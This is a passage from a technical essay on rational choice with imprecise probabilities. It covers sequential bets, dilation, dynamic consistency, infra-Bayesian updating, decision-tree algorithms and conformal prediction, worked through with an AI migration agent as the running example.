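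This protection depends, oddly, on the order of the offers and on who decides. If B came first, the agent would have to accept B instead. Now suppose Annie decides on A, her twin Anjali decides on B, and Annie receives all the winnings. Anjali has the same beliefs and wants only to enrich her sister. Forward Looking lets Annie refuse A, because the later choice isn't hers. Sud thinks personal identity may matter to rationality in this way. That is harder to accept for two software agents that work for the same company, since the company loses the $5 whichever agent was responsible.

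Sud then constructs a puzzle that the rule doesn't solve. A contestant on a game show picks door 1, 2 or 3, then door 4, 5 or 6, and receives the sum of the two payoffs. The probability of H ranges from 0 to 1. Each entry below gives the payoff in dollars if H is true, then the payoff if H is false.

| | Door 4 (4, −4) | Door 5 (−4, 4) | Door 6 (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (9, 5) | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
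| Door 2 (5, 10) | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
| Door 3 (8, 7) | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

Whether or not H is true, doors 2 and 6 together pay more than doors 1 and 5 or doors 3 and 5, and doors 1 and 6 pay more than doors 2 and 4. But at the second choice, each door is best under some distribution: door 5 if h is below 0.25, door 4 if it is above 0.75, and door 6 in between. So whichever door the contestant opens first, a permitted second choice can leave them with a pair that is certain to pay less than another.

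Sud concludes that Elga's argument, repaired with this puzzle, still counts against permissive rules. It doesn't count against Γ-maximin, because a contestant who follows that rule with foresight picks doors 3 and 6. That pair guarantees at least $9, and no other pair guarantees more than $7. E-admissibility applied to whole plans also avoids the bad pairs, but only if the contestant's first choice binds the second.

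### The 2026 debate

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo summarized Elga's paper in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and endorsed its conclusion. Two commenters replied that an agent with a range of probabilities only has to think ahead.

Michael St Jules argued that accepting A rules out ending up with neither bet. On this view, accepting A either turns out better than refusing it or can't be compared with refusing it, and the agent can ignore the cases it can't compare. Grilo objected that a range is supposed to leave A optional. St Jules answered that A is optional when it is the only bet, but need not be when B will follow.

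The answer to Grilo seems right, but the argument for accepting A needs more than foresight. If the agent would accept B in any case, it is choosing between both bets and B alone, and neither is better under every distribution. If it would refuse B in any case, it is choosing between A alone and nothing, and again neither is better under every distribution. Accepting A is clearly better only if the agent would accept B after accepting A and refuse B after refusing A. Γ-maximin produces this pattern because B removes risk for an agent that holds A and adds risk for one that doesn't. E-admissibility doesn't determine what the agent will do, so it needs an additional principle, much like Sud's, for ignoring the cases where the options are incomparable.

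Evan LaForge proposed treating the situation as one choice among four options: accepting A alone, B alone, both or neither. Accepting both is better than accepting neither in every outcome, so the agent rules out refusing both and needs no special rule about plans. A difficulty arises once an agent has settled on B alone and refused A. LaForge says a rational agent doesn't change its mind without new information. But an agent with a range of probabilities never thought B alone better than the alternatives, so if its earlier decision now requires it to accept B, it is following a plan. LaForge acknowledged that the proposal comes close to judging whole sequences of choices, one of the approaches Elga rejects.

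LaForge also considered an agent that doesn't know B is coming. Such an agent may refuse A and then B. LaForge attributes this to its lack of information, and Sud also finds nothing irrational in it. But lack of information is only part of the explanation, because an agent with a single probability would take at least one of the bets even if it didn't expect B. Software agents often don't know what they will face next, and then they can't avoid the problem by planning ahead. For example, suppose the migration agent has already cancelled the migration when the supplier first offers the guarantee. If the agent uses Γ-maximin, it refuses the guarantee as well.

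### What the repaired rules can't permit

Rules that prevent the agent from refusing both bets may also forbid choices that probability ranges were meant to allow. *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* (Bradley 2018) tests Sud's rule and proposals by Moss and Susanna Rinard. Moss's agent rarely switches the distribution it identifies with. Rinard counts an action as definitely forbidden if it is forbidden under every distribution in the set, and refusing both of Elga's bets meets that condition. All three proposals therefore handle Elga's case.

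Bradley turns Ellsberg's puzzle into a sequence, using the urn with 30 red balls and 60 others but with blue in place of black. Someone will draw a ball, put it back and draw again. The agent makes two choices before either draw:

- On the first draw, it can bet on red or on blue.
- On the second draw, it can bet on "not blue" or on "not red".

Each winning bet pays 1. The popular pair is again the bets with known odds, red and then "not red", which together are worth 1. If b is the probability of blue, red followed by "not blue" is worth 4/3 − b, and blue followed by "not red" is worth 2/3 + b. One of these is above 1 unless b is exactly 1/3, where all the plans tie. So no distribution strictly favours the popular pair, and with a small bonus on the blue bet, that pair would be worth less than another plan even when b is 1/3. Bradley concludes that none of the three proposals can make sense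 of a stable preference for known odds.

According to Bradley, Γ-maximin requires the popular pair with or without foresight. That holds if the agent judges each choice separately. But an agent with foresight can hedge by choosing blue and then "not blue". Both draws come from the same urn, so this hedge is worth b + (1 − b) = 1, the same as the popular pair. Γ-maximin then permits the popular pair without requiring it. It still passes Bradley's test, because a theory only has to permit the pattern. Bradley nevertheless regards Γ-maximin as too precise, because it ranks every option, whereas one purpose of using a range of probabilities was to let an agent suspend judgement.

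A defender of the three rules could deny that a preference for known odds is rational. Bradley replies that denying this would weaken the case for credal sets, since Ellsberg's puzzle is one of the standard reasons for using them. The reply has less force against someone who uses a range only because the evidence doesn't support a single number. That person wants the agent's beliefs to match the evidence, and need not want the agent to favour bets with known odds. Bradley also accepts that the two cases may differ, since Elga's bets depend on a single event and the urn bets depend on two draws.

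### Which premise carries the argument?

The argument against permissive rules depends mainly on Separability. Acceptance is hard to reject when the agent knows about both bets, since refusing both leaves it $5 worse off in every outcome than accepting both. An agent with imprecise beliefs can still satisfy Acceptance by applying E-admissibility to whole plans. This rule permits three plans, and it makes each bet optional when that bet is the only one offered. Elga rules it out only because it lets the refusal of A affect what the agent should do about B, which Separability forbids.

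Chandler points out that the agent decides on A and later on B, but never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither. The ordinary principle against choosing a dominated option therefore doesn't apply to either decision, and something else must connect the two. Γ-maximin connects them through prediction, but its pessimism needs its own defence. A permissive rule that handles puzzles like the one with the doors can connect them only through commitment, which Separability rules out.

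Elga's question about why a past plan should bind her has no easy answer for a person like Sally. The designer of an AI agent can answer that an agent that records its plan and keeps to it never gives up the $5 in a sequence it foresaw. But the designer must then accept that two copies of the agent, with the same evidence and offered the same bet, may be required to act differently because one of them refused a different bet a minute earlier.

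## Does learning make the agent abandon its own plan?

An agent using Γ-maximin could handle Elga's two bets by looking ahead because it learned nothing between them. But agents usually learn between choices, for example by running a test or reading a log, and what they learn changes their probabilities.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a later choice, it still prefers to follow the plan it judged best. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, quotes the philosopher Edward McClennen's description of this as consistency "between planned choice and actual choice". An agent that updates a single probability distribution by Bayes' rule is always dynamically consistent. An agent with a credal set may not be, and under Γ-maximin this can lead to a guaranteed loss of money.

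### Updating each distribution

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. In the migration, a warning from the test that is right 80% of the time moves the fault's probability range to roughly 0.17 to 0.63, and a clean result moves it to roughly 0.01 to 0.10.

With this test, the agent keeps to its plan after seeing the result. The best plan under Γ-maximin is to run the migration after a clean result and ask a person after a warning. If p is the initial probability of the fault, the plan is worth 8.4 − 14.8p, which is at least 3.96, while asking without testing is worth 2. After a clean result, running the migration is worth at least 5.2, so the agent runs it. After a warning, running it could be worth as little as −21.6, so the agent asks.

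### When either report widens the range

Suppose an action has utility 10, or −6 if a harmful event D occurs. The probability of D is exactly 0.5, so the action's expected utility is 2 under every distribution in the set. Another event, E, is independent of D and has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Before the outcome is known, the agent will learn whether D and E agree, meaning that both occur or neither does.

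Let e be the probability of E. Both events occur with probability 0.5e, and neither occurs with probability 0.5(1 − e), so the agent will hear "agree" with probability 0.5 whatever e is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of D is 0.5e/0.5 = e after "agree" and 1 − e after "disagree". Either report therefore changes the probability of D from exactly 0.5 to the range 0.1–0.9, and the action's lower expectation falls from 2 to 10 − 16 × 0.9 = −4.4.

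This widening of an event's probability range, whatever an observation shows, is called dilation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study of it. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe it as a uniform loss of precision and point out that it conflicts with Good's result that free evidence is worth having before a final decision. The migration test doesn't dilate the probability of the fault, because a clean result narrows the range.

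*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) retells a simpler example from Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For example, it might always match the first, or always differ from it. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 1/2. After seeing the first toss, whichever way it lands, the agent can only say that this probability is between 0 and 1.

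The range widens even though each distribution in the set has updated correctly. Hearing "agree" is evidence for D if E is likely and evidence against D if E is unlikely, so the agent doesn't know whether the report supports D or counts against it. The range wouldn't widen if the agent knew that e was 0.5, because the report would then have no connection with D.

A better objection is based on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) extends this idea to credal sets. If an agent knew only that it had heard one of the reports that lead it to state a given range, it should still state that range. In the example, both reports lead the agent to say "0.1 to 0.9", but it knows that D occurs on half of all the occasions when it says this.

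### Committing, then paying to cancel

Suppose the agent can commit to the action now and, after hearing the report, cancel it for a fee of 1. It can also decline at the start, which is worth 0. What a Γ-maximin agent does depends on how it treats its own later choices:

| Way of choosing | At the start | After either report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: follows the best-looking plan without foreseeing its later choices | commits (2 beats 0) | cancels (−1 beats −4.4) | loses 1 for certain |
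| Sophisticated: predicts its later choices and plans around them | declines (0 beats −1) | has nothing to decide | gets 0 |
| Resolute: sticks to its plan | commits | keeps the action | expects 2 under every distribution |

The naive agent pays 1 for nothing, whatever happens to D and E. The person who sells it the cancellation doesn't need to know anything the agent doesn't.

The sophisticated agent avoids the sure loss by giving up an action whose expected value is 2 under every distribution in its set. It would also pay any amount below 2 not to hear the report, because without the report it would commit and not want to cancel. Elga had this kind of behaviour in mind when he withdrew his original charge against Γ-maximin but said the rule had other faults.

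Under a single distribution, the expected value of a plan equals the average of its expected values after each possible report, weighted by how likely each report is. Giang points out that backward induction depends on this law. Lower expectations don't obey it. After "agree", the worst case for the action is e = 0.9, and after "disagree" it is e = 0.1. The expected values in those two worst cases average −4.4, but no distribution in the set is the worst case after both reports. For any single value of e, the expected values after the two reports average 2, because a bad one after one report is offset by a good one after the other.

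### The other rules in the same example

Giang notes that the Hurwicz rule is also known to be dynamically inconsistent. In this example, whether the inconsistency arises depends on the weight λ that the rule puts on the lower expectation. After either report, keeping the action scores 8.4 − 12.8λ, so the agent cancels if λ is above about 0.73.

If λ is below about 0.27, the agent abandons its plan in the opposite direction, by keeping an action it had planned to cancel. At the start, it plans to cancel after one of the reports and keep the action after the other, because such a plan could be worth as much as 3.7. If it then receives the report after which it planned to cancel, keeping the action could be worth as much as 8.4, so it keeps the action. This change of plan doesn't produce a sure loss.

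In the D and E example, the midpoint rule keeps the action because the midpoint stays at 0.5 after either report. The rule can still make the agent abandon its plan in other cases, because updating the midpoint of the original range can give a different probability from taking the midpoint of the updated range. After a warning in the migration, the first method gives 0.46 and the second gives 0.40. If a job is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is below 0.43, the agent would plan to refuse it after a warning, but then accept it when the warning came. Minimax regret also keeps the action in the D and E example, since after either report keeping it falls short of the best choice by at most 3.4, while cancelling can fall short by 9.4.

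E-admissibility allows the agent to cancel or keep after either report. After "agree", cancelling is best if e is above about 0.69 and keeping is best if e is below that. After "disagree", cancelling is best if e is below about 0.31. But the plan of cancelling after both reports is worth −1 at every value of e, so it isn't E-admissible at the start.

An agent that chooses an E-admissible plan at the start can carry it out without breaking the rule. This is an advantage over Γ-maximin, which forbids the agent from following its plan. But an agent that forgets its plan and chooses again after the report may cancel every time, and then it loses 1 for certain, as the naive Γ-maximin agent does.

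### Enlarging the set

One remedy is to make the credal set rectangular, so that the agent always follows its plan. Each distribution in the set gives the probability of each report and the probability of D after each report. The set is rectangular if, whenever the agent takes the probabilities of the reports from one distribution, the probability of D after "agree" from a second, and the probability of D after "disagree" from a third, the result is also in the set.

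The set in the example isn't rectangular. If the probability of D is 0.9 after "agree", it must be 0.1 after "disagree", since both figures come from e = 0.9. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one removes this constraint, so it includes a distribution under which D has probability 0.9 after either report, and therefore 0.9 before the report too.

With the enlarged set, the agent starts with a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for the probability of D. The action's lower expectation is then −4.4, so the agent declines it and will not regret that choice when the report comes. But to be consistent in this way, the agent has given up its knowledge that the probability of D is exactly 0.5.

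According to Grünwald and Halpern, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced rectangularity in its general form in 2003. They used a slightly different notion of consistency, which applies to any two plans. If the agent would prefer one to the other whatever it learned, it should also prefer that one before learning anything. They proved that a rectangular set guarantees this under Γ-maximin if every distribution in the set gives every observation a positive probability. They also proved a converse, that an agent whose preferences are consistent in this way can be represented as using Γ-maximin with a rectangular set.

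Grünwald and Halpern prove a similar result about optimal plans, for a single observation and finitely many actions. If the set of probabilities is rectangular, choosing by Γ-maximin after each observation always produces a plan that was optimal at the start. Rectangularity isn't necessary, though. In their example, an agent observes a fair coin and knows the coin is irrelevant to some other event, which is either certain to occur or certain not to. The agent's set isn't rectangular, but updating still produces an optimal plan.

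Using a rectangular set can also make an agent doubt things it has good reason to believe. Suppose the agent is sure that a coin toss has no bearing on an event, but doesn't know whether the event's probability is 1/3 or 2/3. A rectangular set must also include a distribution under which the probability is 1/3 after heads and 2/3 after tails, so the agent can no longer be sure that the toss is irrelevant.

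The distributions the agent must add to its set depend on what it expects to hear. If it expected no report about D and E, it would not need to enlarge the set and would accept the action. Expecting a report can therefore change its decision even though its evidence about D stays the same. This may be tolerable as a precaution, but it is hard to accept as an account of what the agent should believe.

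### Ignoring the report

The agent could instead keep its original set and ignore the report. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, describe a doctor who is deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would ignore the address.

Suppose the doctor knows that two thirds of such patients have flu, and wants only to diagnose correctly as often as possible. If she ignores the address and always diagnoses flu, she is wrong a third of the time. If she updates each distribution on the address, the probability of flu could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the address is. Under Γ-maximin, she then chooses a diagnosis by tossing a fair coin, and is wrong half the time.

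Grünwald and Halpern prove that no plan for using the address can guarantee better results than ignoring it. Always diagnosing flu has the same error rate under every distribution the doctor considers possible. Under one of them the address is irrelevant, so using it cannot lower the error rate. The same argument applies to the example with D and E, because the set includes e = 0.5, which makes the report irrelevant to D. Keeping the action whatever the agent hears is therefore the best plan, with a guaranteed expectation of 2.

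The argument fails if the agent knows enough about E to tell whether "agree" is evidence for or against D. If the probability of E were between 0.7 and 0.9, for example, "agree" would always be evidence for D. Cancelling after "agree" and keeping the action after "disagree" would then be worth at least 2.1, slightly more than ignoring the report. So an agent can't ignore every report that widens its ranges. It has to work out how much each report could improve a whole plan.

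Sometimes neither ignoring the evidence nor updating on it gives the best plan. Grünwald and Halpern show this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door for a small fee. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses between doors 2 and 3 when the car is behind door 1.

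The best plan is to always switch, which wins two thirds of the time. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened sees no reason to pay the fee and stays with door 1. A contestant who updates each distribution ends up with probabilities for door 1 ranging from 0 to 1/2, and under Γ-maximin then switches only about half the time.

### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern argue that whether the agent should update on the report or ignore it depends on what the agent is protecting itself against. They describe two games to show this. In both, a bookie picks a distribution from the credal set and wins whatever the agent loses.

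In the first game, the bookie picks the distribution, which in the example means a value of e, before the report arrives. An agent that keeps the action expects 2 whatever value the bookie picks. In the second game, the bookie picks after hearing the report. The bookie can choose e = 0.9 after "agree" and e = 0.1 after "disagree", so the action is worth −4.4 either way and the agent is right to cancel. Planning at the start is optimal in the first game, and updating is optimal in the second. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the agent isn't really inconsistent if it keeps track of which game it is playing.

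The second game also gives a reason to use a rectangular set. A bookie who can wait for the report can make D likely after either report, so an agent facing such a bookie would be wrong to start with a probability of exactly 0.5 for D. The agent's initial set should therefore include the distributions that rectangularity adds.

Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents have no opponent, but the games still give a designer reason to ask whether anyone who hears the report can then affect whether the harm occurs. If the migration script either already has the fault or doesn't, the first game is the better model, and a cautious agent has no reason to cancel in the example. If an attacker can read the test results and then tamper with the backup, the second game fits better.

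### What free evidence is worth

Free evidence can't have negative value for an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance. Iskandar (2026) proves this for Γ-maximin in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*. The value of a piece of information is the highest lower expectation of any plan that can use it, minus the highest lower expectation of any single action chosen without it. The plans that can use the information include those that take the same action whatever the information turns out to be. Each of these has the same lower expectation as the action it takes, so the difference can't be negative.

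The proof depends on the agent being able to ignore what it learns. Iskandar gives a case in which it can't. The agent can decline a bet and get 0, or take it and win 1 if two events agree (both occur or neither does) and lose 1 if they differ. Before choosing, it sees whether the first event has occurred. Under one distribution the events always agree, and under the other they always differ. If the agent has to bet after one observation and decline after the other, its lower expectation is −1/2. Always declining is worth 0, so the information is worth −1/2.

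In the example with D and E, the report is worth 0 to a resolute agent, which gets 2 with or without it. It is worth −2 to the sophisticated agent and −3 to the naive one. Nobody forces these two agents to cancel, but they can't carry out a plan to ignore the report, because they will want to cancel after hearing it. By contrast, the migration test is worth 1.96 to a Γ-maximin agent, because it raises the lower expectation from 2 to 3.96.

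The value of information also depends on whether one computes it for Γ-maximin or for each distribution separately. If the migration agent could find out for certain whether the fault is present, it would run the migration when the fault is absent and ask a person otherwise. This plan has an expected value of 10 − 8p.

| Probability of the fault | Best value without the information | Value with it | Gain |
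|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.16 | 2 | 8.72 | 6.72 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

Under Γ-maximin the gain is 7.6 − 2 = 5.6. Calculated separately for each distribution in the set, the gain runs from 2.1 to 6.72, and it is largest for a distribution in the middle of the set, where the agent is least sure what to do. Iskandar proves that the smallest gain from perfect information always occurs at an extreme point of the set, but the largest need not. Someone who checked only the two ends here would therefore underestimate how much the information could be worth.

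The gap matters in Iskandar's application of the method to a decision about treating the side effects of chemotherapy, which uses twelve combinations of evidence and all their weighted averages. Perfect information is worth between £84 and £514 per patient, depending on the distribution, but at most £349 under any of the twelve combinations themselves. Under Γ-maximin it is worth about £189.

Learning can be worth more under Γ-maximin than under any single distribution in the set. Suppose an agent knows nothing about which of two states holds. One action yields 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the other action does the reverse. Learning the state raises the agent's lower expectation from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, but under any single distribution the gain is at most 1. This happens only because the agent can't randomise. If it could, choosing between the actions with a fair coin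 would guarantee an expected value of 0 without learning the state, so learning would add only 1.

### What it costs to keep a plan

Resolute choice gives the best result in the example, and the theorem about free evidence relies on it. Its drawback is that after hearing the report, the agent keeps an action with a lower expectation of −4.4 when it could cancel for 1, even though its own rule now ranks cancelling higher. Elga's objection about Sally applies here too.

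Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, object to resolute choice mainly because of the computation it requires. A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start, and the number of plans grows very quickly. Suppose a decision with two options comes after two observations, each with four possible results. The agent could face 16 situations, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to settle this one decision in advance. Kikuti and colleagues therefore prefer sophisticated choice for agents with limited computing power.

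A resolute agent also has to notice when something happens that its plan didn't allow for. In the example, the agent considered both reports before it committed, so neither gives it a reason to reconsider. If it learned instead that the −6 should have been −600, it would have to make a new plan, which a program that never revisits its decisions would fail to do.

### Counting the branch that didn't happen

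Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, builds the plan into the update itself. The version in Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, replaces each probability distribution with a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a fixed amount of value. The pair gives a plan with payoff f the value

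λE_μ[f] + b,

and the agent chooses the plan whose lowest value across all the pairs is highest.

When the agent observes an event L, ordinary updating discards everything that would have happened if L had been false. The infra-Bayesian update instead moves the value of those branches into b:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here μL is the part of μ in which L is true, g gives the payoff of each history, and μ((1 − L)g) is the expected payoff from the part of μ in which L is false. The agent then rescales all the pairs in the same way, which doesn't affect how it ranks its options.

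Suppose the agent in the example committed to the action and now hears "agree". It had planned to keep the action after "disagree" as well. The two ends of the range for e are enough for the calculation:

| | e = 0.1 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the action, "agree" branch | 4.2 | −2.2 |
| Cancelling, "agree" branch | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Value carried over from the "disagree" branch | −2.2 | 4.2 |
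| Total if the agent keeps the action | 2 | 2 |
| Total if the agent cancels | −2.7 | 3.7 |

The lowest total is 2 for keeping the action and −2.7 for cancelling, so the agent keeps it, as planned. (Aryal and colleagues require b to be at least 0. Adding 6 to every payoff ensures this without changing the comparison.) The value e = 0.9 makes the action look so bad after "agree", but it would have made the action look good after "disagree". Carrying that value over lets the agent take into account that its plan was hedged.

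If the set contains one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues also show that the agent needs to track only the extreme points of the set, because the update never creates new ones. Kosoy and Appel designed the rule to preserve dynamic consistency, and it does so here without enlarging the set or ignoring the report.

One drawback is that the agent's choice after "agree" depends on what would have happened after "disagree", even though the agent now knows that "disagree" is false. Anyone who thinks a rational agent should consider only what can still happen will reject this, for much the same reason that Elga rejects resolute choice.

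The agent must also know what it would have done in the other branch. Suppose it assumes it would have cancelled after "disagree". The value carried over is then −0.5 at every e. The lowest total is −2.7 for keeping the action and −1 for cancelling, so the agent cancels. The update can therefore keep the agent on a bad plan as well as a good one. It protects the agent only if the agent has already found the best complete plan, and finding that plan is the hard part of resolute choice.

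### Seidenfeld's tree

Learning can cause trouble even when it says nothing about the uncertain event. Teddy Seidenfeld showed this with a decision tree, a diagram of an agent's successive choices and the chance events between them. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, give a version of it. An event F has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and someone will toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with F. The agent can buy one of these:

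- For 0.40, a sure payment of 0.40.
- For 0.40, a combined bet that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and F occurs, or if it lands tails and F doesn't occur. (Another option swaps heads and tails.)
- For 0.35, the right to see the coin land and then choose between a sure 0.40, a bet that pays 1 if F occurs, and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't.

The combined bet wins with probability 0.5 whatever the probability of F is, so it is worth 0.10 after subtracting its price. With the last option, the agent could make the same bet for 0.05 less, by betting on F after heads and against F after tails. But once the coin has landed, either bet on its own has a lower expectation of 0.25, so a Γ-maximin agent takes the sure 0.40 and ends up with 0.05. A sophisticated agent foresees this and buys the combined bet, in effect paying an extra 0.05 to prevent itself from choosing later.

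As soon as the coin lands, the probability of winning the combined bet dilates from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, while the range for F stays the same.

Under E-admissibility the agent never takes the sure 0.40 after the toss, because at every probability of F one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5. It can therefore buy the cheaper option and use it as planned. Seidenfeld's comparison favours E-admissibility, and the result holds beyond this tree, provided that every observation has a positive probability. If part of a plan isn't best under any updated distribution, replacing that part would improve the whole plan under every distribution in the original set, so the agent can safely discard that part.

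Kikuti and colleagues point out that maximality has the same property, but interval dominance doesn't. They construct a tree in which interval dominance discards an action at a later choice, although it keeps a plan containing that action at the start. Γ-maximax and the Hurwicz rule can do this too.

### Solving decision trees

These results determine what an algorithm can do with a decision tree. Kikuti and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last choice. At each choice it applies the agent's rule, keeps the partial plans the rule permits, and combines them with those kept from other branches. For example, if a chance event leads to three later choices and the algorithm keeps two partial plans at each, there are eight combinations. The algorithm then applies the rule again at the preceding choice.

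For E-admissibility and maximality, the algorithm gives exactly the plans the agent would keep if it compared every complete plan at the start. For Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, the Hurwicz rule and interval dominance, it gives the choices of a sophisticated agent, which may not include the best complete plan. In the example with D and E, a Γ-maximin agent following the algorithm would decline.

Finding a plan's lower expectation can be difficult, because the probabilities along each path are multiplied together and several of them may be unknown. The problem becomes a linear program if the limits on each probability don't depend on the others. Kikuti and colleagues solved such programs quickly for trees with up to ten events. A general method that handles products of unknown probabilities directly took minutes on the same kind of problem with only five events, and often failed to converge.

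When the limits are separate in this way, Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax, the Hurwicz rule and interval dominance need even less computation, because the algorithm can replace everything after a later choice with a single interval of expected utility. This shortcut fails for E-admissibility and maximality, because the interval doesn't record which distribution produced which value.

Treating the limits as separate has the same drawback as making a set rectangular, because the agent loses the information that connects one branch to another. In a slightly altered version of Seidenfeld's tree, E-admissibility allowed three plans when the event had the same unknown probability on every branch. When Kikuti and colleagues let the probability differ from branch to branch, the rule excluded only the option of paying 0.40 for a sure 0.40.

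## How does a conformal prediction set relate to a set of probabilities?

The decision rules all start from a credal set, but an agent seldom has one. More often it has a trained model and a record of past outcomes. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, uses the model and the record to produce a prediction set, which lists outcomes without their probabilities. An agent can convert a prediction set into a credal set in several ways, which can give different estimates of how bad an action might be.

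### From past scores to a set of outcomes

Suppose a migration can end in no harm, minor harm or severe harm. Going ahead loses 0, 4 or 1,000 units respectively, while asking a person always loses 8. Because these are losses, the worst case is the highest expected loss. The agent has a model that gives each outcome a probability, and records of 99 past migrations that its engineers kept out of the model's training data.

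The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Give each past case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly its outcome fitted the model's forecast. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
2. For the new migration, work out the score that each possible outcome would have.
3. For each possible outcome, count the past scores that are at least as high, add 1 for the new case itself, and divide by 100, the total number of cases. The result is the outcome's p-value.
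4. Keep every outcome whose p-value is above α, an error rate that the designer fixes in advance.

| Outcome | Model's probability | Score | Past scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.70 | 0.30 | 99 | 1 |
| Minor harm | 0.28 | 0.72 | 29 | 0.30 |
| Severe harm | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.03 |

At α = 0.05, the prediction set contains no harm and minor harm.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain why this works in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The score of the new case's true outcome is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The true outcome has a p-value of 0.05 or less only if its score is among the five highest, which happens at most 5% of the time. So the prediction set contains the true outcome with probability at least 95%. This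 holds however bad the model is, though a bad model tends to produce larger sets.

A Bayesian model gives no such guarantee if its assumptions are wrong. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, tested a flexible Bayesian model on data with very heavy tails. Its 90% prediction intervals contained the next observation only 73% of the time after 20 observations, and 85% after 40.

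Exchangeability can fail too. The company might change its database software after collecting the records, or the agent's own actions might affect the outcomes.

### What the 95% averages over

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over the past cases the agent might have collected, the new cases it might face and their outcomes. Conditional coverage would require 95% coverage for each kind of case.

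Suppose the model makes the forecast in the table for every migration. Out of every 100 migrations, 70 do no harm, 27 do minor harm and 3 do severe harm. Six of the 100 use an old database format, but the format is not an input to the model. Three of those six do severe harm and the other three do no harm. The prediction set contains the true outcome in 97% of all migrations, but in only half of those with the old format.

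Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful conditional coverage when cases vary continuously. A method can guarantee coverage for groups that the designer names in advance, but this takes more data. With about six past migrations in the old format, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or about 0.14, so at α = 0.05 the set for that group would always contain all three outcomes.

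Colombo (2026) shows in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* how uneven coverage can be. If the average miss rate is at most α, coverage is at least 1 − α/δ for at least a share 1 − δ of cases. At α = 0.05, coverage is at least 50% for nine cases in ten and at least 80% for three in four, but up to 5% of cases could have no coverage at all.

Colombo also derives a bound that improves if coverage varies little from case to case. On four datasets, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. If these estimates are accurate, the lower bound on coverage for nine cases in ten rises from 50% to 58–70%.

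An agent usually calibrates once and then reuses the same past cases, so those cases could also happen to be unrepresentative. This risk shrinks quickly as the number of cases grows. By a bound that Colombo takes from earlier work, an agent with 1,000 past cases has less than a 1% chance of coverage below 90%.

Hullman and colleagues warn that applied papers sometimes present conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which marginal coverage doesn't justify.

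### Every distribution that respects the error rate

The simplest way to get a credal set is to include every distribution that gives the prediction set a probability of at least 1 − α. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) uses this construction. In the example, severe harm can then have any probability from 0 to 0.05, and the other two outcomes can share the rest in any way.

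Wang and Dobriban show that an action's upper expected loss is its worst loss inside the prediction set, plus α times any amount by which its worst loss outside the set exceeds that. For going ahead with the migration, this is 4 + 0.05 × (1,000 − 4) = 53.8. The distribution that produces this value gives minor harm a probability of 0.95 and severe harm a probability of 0.05.

This construction ignores how far each p-value is from α. The prediction set is the same for every α from 0.03 to just below 0.30, but the upper expected loss is 33.88 at α = 0.03 and 103.6 at α = 0.10. The agent can't choose a convenient α after seeing the p-values, because the coverage guarantee applies only to an α fixed in advance. More evidence also can't bring the upper expected loss below 50 while α stays at 0.05, because some distribution in the set always assigns severe harm a probability of at least 5%.

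### Using all the p-values

Cella and Martin use the p-values of all the outcomes and define the upper probability of an event as the largest p-value of any outcome in it. Severe harm then has an upper probability of 0.03. Harm of either kind has an upper probability of 0.30, the larger of 0.30 and 0.03. The credal set contains every distribution that gives no event more than its upper probability.

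Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, give a convenient way to find the worst case. Every distribution in the set divides its probability into portions that correspond to the gaps between successive p-values:

- A portion of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 must go to no harm.
- A portion of 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 can go to no harm or minor harm.
- A portion of 0.03 can go anywhere.

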